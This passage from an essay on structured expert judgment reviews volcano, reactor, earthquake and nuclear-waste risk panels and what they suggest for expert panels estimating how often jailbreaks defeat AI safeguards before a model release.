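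Scientists also disagreed about who counted as an expert. Tazieff trusted long experience of erupting volcanoes, while Claude Allègre, a geochemist and the new head of the Paris institute where Tazieff worked, trusted specialised measurements. According to Devès, Ribémont and Komorowski (2021), in *Le politiste face aux volcans*, they also disagreed about the scientist's job. Allègre thought scientists should inform the authorities and leave the decision to them, while Tazieff thought that a scientist's reading of the evidence was already a political act. In *What is to be forecast* (1979), Tazieff argued that predicting the start of an eruption, which was what most people were asking for, was superfluous because the worst explosions come later.

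A scored panel could have tested both men on questions about past eruptions, but it could not have resolved their disagreement about the scientist's role. Even a good estimate would have been hard to use because the president demanded zero risk. Under that standard, a 1% risk and a 40% risk require the same response.

### Montserrat from 1995

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the British island of Montserrat began erupting in July 1995. According to Devès and colleagues, the scientists who responded had learned from Guadeloupe and set out to make their uncertainty explicit. They used Cooke's classical model, which scores experts on test questions, many times in the first two years. Hincks and colleagues write that a carefully targeted session, including the test questions, took about an hour, and the analysis took about another hour.

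On 25 June 1997 a flow of hot gas and rock on Montserrat killed at least 19 people who had entered the exclusion zone against official advice. That summer, scientists gave the authorities probabilities of deaths in the north of the island, but officials could not tell whether the figures meant that the north was "safe" because nobody had set a limit to compare them with.

Volcanologists from the Caribbean, Britain and the United States met in Antigua in December 1997 to produce something officials could use. They debated each question together, answered it individually, and repeated it if the answers showed that someone had misunderstood it. One question concerned an explosion on Montserrat 100 times more intense than any so far. The island had probably had no such explosion in 30,000 years, but the experts would not call it impossible.

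Risk analysts entered the estimates into a branching diagram. For each kind of eruption, they multiplied its probability by the chance that it would hit a given area and by the share of people there it would harm. A computer repeated the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat* (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998) reported the results for four ways of distributing the population.

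| Where people live | Chance of at least one death in six months | Chance of at least 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Nobody in the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |
| Everyone in the northernmost zone | 0.12–0.15% | 0.04% |

The table shows officials how much each policy would reduce the chance of a death. Enforcing the existing exclusion zone would cut it by a factor of about 25, and moving everyone north of the mountain would roughly halve the remaining risk. A release committee could use the same kind of table, with rows for releasing a model as it is, with stricter monitoring, or to fewer customers.

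Baxter and colleagues called the results preliminary because they had no time to show them to the whole scientific group. For the public, they converted each person's risk into the broad bands used by England's chief medical officer, in which a yearly risk of death between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is "low". Each word therefore had a fixed numerical meaning, unlike "very low" in Anthropic's February report.

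The British government appointed a risk panel in 1997 and replaced it in 2003 with a standing Scientific Advisory Committee. According to *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015), the committee usually met every six months and used the classical model to estimate the probability of 10 to 30 events, such as a large dome collapse, over the following year. It kept the same method so that officials could compare successive assessments. Within weeks of each meeting, it published a summary of four or five pages and a full technical report. The observatory on the island handled day-to-day warnings separately.

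Each assessment was valid only until the next significant event at the volcano, when the committee had to revise it. An AI panel needs the same rule, because a new public jailbreak could quickly make its estimate obsolete.

Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the committee's probabilities against what happened, using a skill score borrowed from weather forecasting:

skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecast / squared error of a baseline forecast)

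A positive score means the forecast beat the baseline, and 83% of the 75 forecasts about life-threatening events beat it. Few expert panels have checked so many of their real forecasts, as opposed to answers to test questions.

But the baseline was an "uninformed" one, which is easy to beat. If it gave every event a 50% chance, for example, a forecaster who gave 10% to something that did not happen would score 0.96. Forecasters could earn many such scores just by knowing that big explosions are rare. The rate of past events, a plain average of the same experts, or the observatory director's own guess would be a harder baseline to beat. The score also doesn't show whether weighting the experts helped. The people who did the check had helped to run the assessments.

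The safety record is good but just as hard to credit to the panel. Aspinall and Wadge report that the volcano has killed nobody since June 1997, and that several later flows could easily have caused deaths if officials had not updated the access restrictions. They also admit that few if any changes to the zones can be directly linked to the committee's advice, because officials never formally explained their reasons. Montserrat also had no official level of tolerable risk to compare the committee's estimates with. A panel advising an AI company would have the same problem if the company kept its limit secret or never set one.

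The Montserrat panels kept disagreements among experts from becoming a public fight like the one on Guadeloupe, and they gave officials a consistent series of estimates for more than 17 years. How much risk the islanders should accept remained unsettled.

### Reactor accidents

Serious reactor accidents are so rare that nuclear engineers could not estimate the risk by counting them. The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calculated it from the failure rates of parts. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, traced how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core. Where data on a part were thin, the team used experts' estimates, which often differed widely. The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

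In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's approach. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that their error ranges were "greatly understated". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

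American plants had run for some 400 reactor-years by then, so at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of such an accident so far was about 2%. An event that unlikely can still happen, so one accident can't show that the estimate was wrong. The study had also correctly found that small leaks and operators' mistakes, which together caused the accident, mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that had worried designers. It was therefore more useful for identifying how accidents happen than for estimating how often.

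The commission's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and appeared in final form in 1990. After critics objected to the informal use of experts in the 1987 draft, the organisers trained the experts in probability, had them present evidence to one another, interviewed them individually, recorded their reasons and averaged their distributions with equal weights. They did not score the experts on test questions. For accidents that start inside the plant, the average estimates of core damage ran from about 4 in a million per year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 340 in a million at Zion in Illinois, before later changes to that plant.

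NUREG-1150 settled which kinds of accident deserved attention at each plant, and regulators used its methods for years. The probabilities themselves stayed untested.

### Two earthquake studies and one expert

Earthquake estimates showed the weakness of untested panels most clearly. In the 1980s two groups estimated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the power companies. Both used qualified experts and much the same earthquake records, but Livermore's estimates were often far higher. Because there was no clear way to choose between them, NUREG-1150 calculated the risk of earthquake damage to the core at two plants using each set of estimates.

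| Core damage per million reactor-years | Livermore median | EPRI median | Livermore mean | EPRI mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, Virginia | 15 | 6 | 120 | 25 |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | 4 | 0.7 | 77 | 3 |

The medians differ by a factor of about 2.5 at Surry and 6 at Peach Bottom, but the means differ by factors of about 5 and 25. A few very high estimates raised Livermore's means. Many of them came from one of its five experts on ground motion, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others'.

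A linear pool averages the experts' probabilities, so one high estimate can dominate the result. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times the four experts' estimate, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it.

Operating experience could hardly show which study was right. If every plant had Peach Bottom's risk, 100 reactors running for 50 years would have a 68% chance of no such accident using Livermore's mean estimate and a 98% chance using EPRI's. An accident-free record would only slightly favour EPRI's lower risk estimate.

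The regulator, the Energy Department and EPRI therefore asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) why the studies differed. In 1997 it reported that the problem lay mainly in how the studies had used their experts, and much less in the science. By then, Livermore had questioned its experts again and produced new estimates much closer to EPRI's. The committee proposed four levels of study, chosen according to how much was at stake and how much experts disagreed.

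| Level | Who makes the judgment | How they learn what others think |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One analyst or a small team | They read the published work |
| 2 | The same | They also contact specialists who hold competing views |
| 3 | The same | They bring the specialists together to debate in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of experts, each making a full evaluation | A facilitator runs the workshops and combines the evaluations |

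The committee also distinguished proponents, who argue for a theory, from evaluators, who must weigh every credible theory, including ones they dislike. An expert may take both roles, but not at the same time. This would suit reviewer A, who could first argue that general jailbreaks are common and then have to assess the case against that view.

SSHAC's procedure has probably done more than any other to end disputes between sponsors. In 2012 the regulator, the Energy Department and EPRI published a single model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, based on a Level 3 study. But agreement on a process does not show that the estimates are accurate, and the procedure does not require scoring experts on test questions. In Switzerland in 2004, a Level 4 study estimated much higher hazards for nuclear plants than earlier work had. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for one of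 the plants, argued that the method was flawed and that its results conflicted with the record of past earthquakes. His employer had an interest in a lower figure, but scoring the experts, which nobody had done, would have answered part of his objection.

### A volcano under a nuclear waste store

The US Energy Department needed the probability of an even rarer event at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it planned to bury nuclear waste. The youngest volcano nearby erupted about 80,000 years ago. In 1996, after a series of workshops and field trips, ten experts estimated the annual probability that rising magma would cut through the repository. Their combined mean was 1.5 in 100 million, with a 90% range from about 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 20 million.

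The mean mattered because the rules let the department ignore any event with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million per year. The panel's mean was just above that, so the department had to work out what an eruption would do to the waste. Most of the 90% range, on a logarithmic scale, lay below the cut-off. A slightly different choice of experts could have put the mean below it too.

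The panel settled whether to include volcanoes in the safety analysis, but the probability remained in dispute. Scientists working for the regulator preferred an estimate of 1 to 10 in 100 million a year, and new magnetic surveys suggested more buried volcanic rock than the panel had known about, so the department convened a second panel. No one will ever be able to check either panel's estimate against what happens, because the expected wait for an event is tens of millions of years.

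### Doubts about expert estimates of rare accidents

Supporters of structured judgment can cite many studies in which scored panels did well on held-out test questions, as well as the forecasts for the Montserrat volcano. Neither is much evidence that the methods can estimate the risk of a core melt or of magma under a waste store. Rae and Alexander, who write about safety engineering, think the methods can make such estimates look more reliable without making them so.

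They ask how an expert could estimate a risk better than anyone else. An expert might have information that others lack, such as records of past accidents, or might just be good at forecasting in general. An expert might also understand the causes well enough to calculate what will happen, as an engineer does with a loaded bridge. Major accidents are too rare for past cases to help. Their rarity also makes general forecasting skill hard to identify, because it shows only in a record of past forecasts. That leaves knowledge of causes, which they trust only where the mechanisms are local and well understood.

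Low target failure rates make the problem worse. Even the least demanding rates in the standards for safety-critical systems are too low to demonstrate, so the people who estimate them never find out if they were right. Rae and Alexander conclude that such an estimate amounts to an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, expressed as a probability. They would rather have experts describe the sources of danger and the strength of the evidence than put a number on the risk.

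The objection holds for one-in-a-million probabilities, and no scoring rule fixes that. A facilitator who has tested reviewers on jailbreak rates has learned very little about how well they estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic. But the objection is much weaker for events that happen often enough to check, and the answer to the invented panel's question about 400 sealed requests is known in 90 days. Replacing numbers with description also makes it harder to weigh a risk against the cost of acting on it. Tomblin's 12.5% could be compared with the cost of moving 73,000 people, but "serious but not critical", the observatory director's phrase that April, could not.

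The record as a whole is therefore too weak to call structured expert judgment proven. Nobody has checked most of the nuclear estimates. The best evidence that structured judgment works on real decisions comes from one island, where the same small community of scientists ran the panels and graded them.

### Volcanoes and reactors compared with AI safeguards

The physics of magma doesn't change in response to a risk assessment, so the Montserrat scientists could learn from other volcanoes and from computer models. But attackers of AI models adapt, and developers repair their filters in response, so the quantity a panel is estimating changes. Knowledge of causes, the advantage that Rae and Alexander consider most plausible, is harder to get for AI safeguards and goes out of date faster.

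The nuclear studies offer little help with attackers, because the Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage. American regulators address that danger by describing an attacking force, with its numbers, weapons and inside help, and requiring each plant to be able to defeat it. An AI company could do this too, for example by requiring its safeguards to hold for 90 days against 100 paid testers with ordinary accounts. A panel would then have a fixed attacker to consider, but someone would still have to judge whether real attackers are stronger.

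An AI developer may have only a few weeks to get a panel's judgment before a release, and by the next release the model, its safeguards and the known jailbreaks have all changed. By contrast, the Montserrat committee used one method on one volcano for more than 17 years, and SSHAC's higher levels take years to complete. A short deadline need not rule out a panel, since the early Montserrat sessions took a couple of hours, but those scientists had been watching the volcano for months and received new monitoring data every day. A standing panel that follows a developer's models throughout the year would be closer to that situation than one assembled for each release.

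AI panels could also learn faster. If five developers each released four models a year and evaluated each on a sealed test set, their panels would have 20 outcomes a year to score, whereas Aspinall and Wadge had 110 to check after 17 years. This works only for common failures. For a catastrophe, an AI panel would have as little feedback as the experts on Yucca Mountain, and no stable physics to base its estimates on.

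Panels on AI safeguards are at a clearer disadvantage in access to data. The error about fresh glass on Guadeloupe came to light because another laboratory could examine the ash. The two American earthquake studies drew on records that any seismologist could consult, which let SSHAC find out why the studies disagreed. But the logs that would expose a similar mistake about a model's filters belong to the developer. Even among volcanologists, failure to share all data is a cause of friction, according to *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises*, by Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues. A panel on safeguards should have at least one outside group with the right to rerun the developer's key tests on the original records.

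The biggest difference is in the decision-maker's incentives. On Montserrat, the British government was responsible for the islanders' safety and would also have been blamed for an unnecessary evacuation, so it had reason to want the risk estimated accurately. An AI company profits from releasing its models, and it also chooses whether to convene a panel, who sits on it and what they see.

The earthquake studies are the nearest precedent because the power companies, like AI developers, had money at stake. Their institute's estimates were the lower ones. SSHAC attributed the gap mainly to procedure, and Livermore's figures fell when it questioned its experts again, so the industry's study was not simply biased. But anyone relying on that study alone would not have known that qualified experts could produce a figure 25 times higher, which the regulator learned by paying for its own study.
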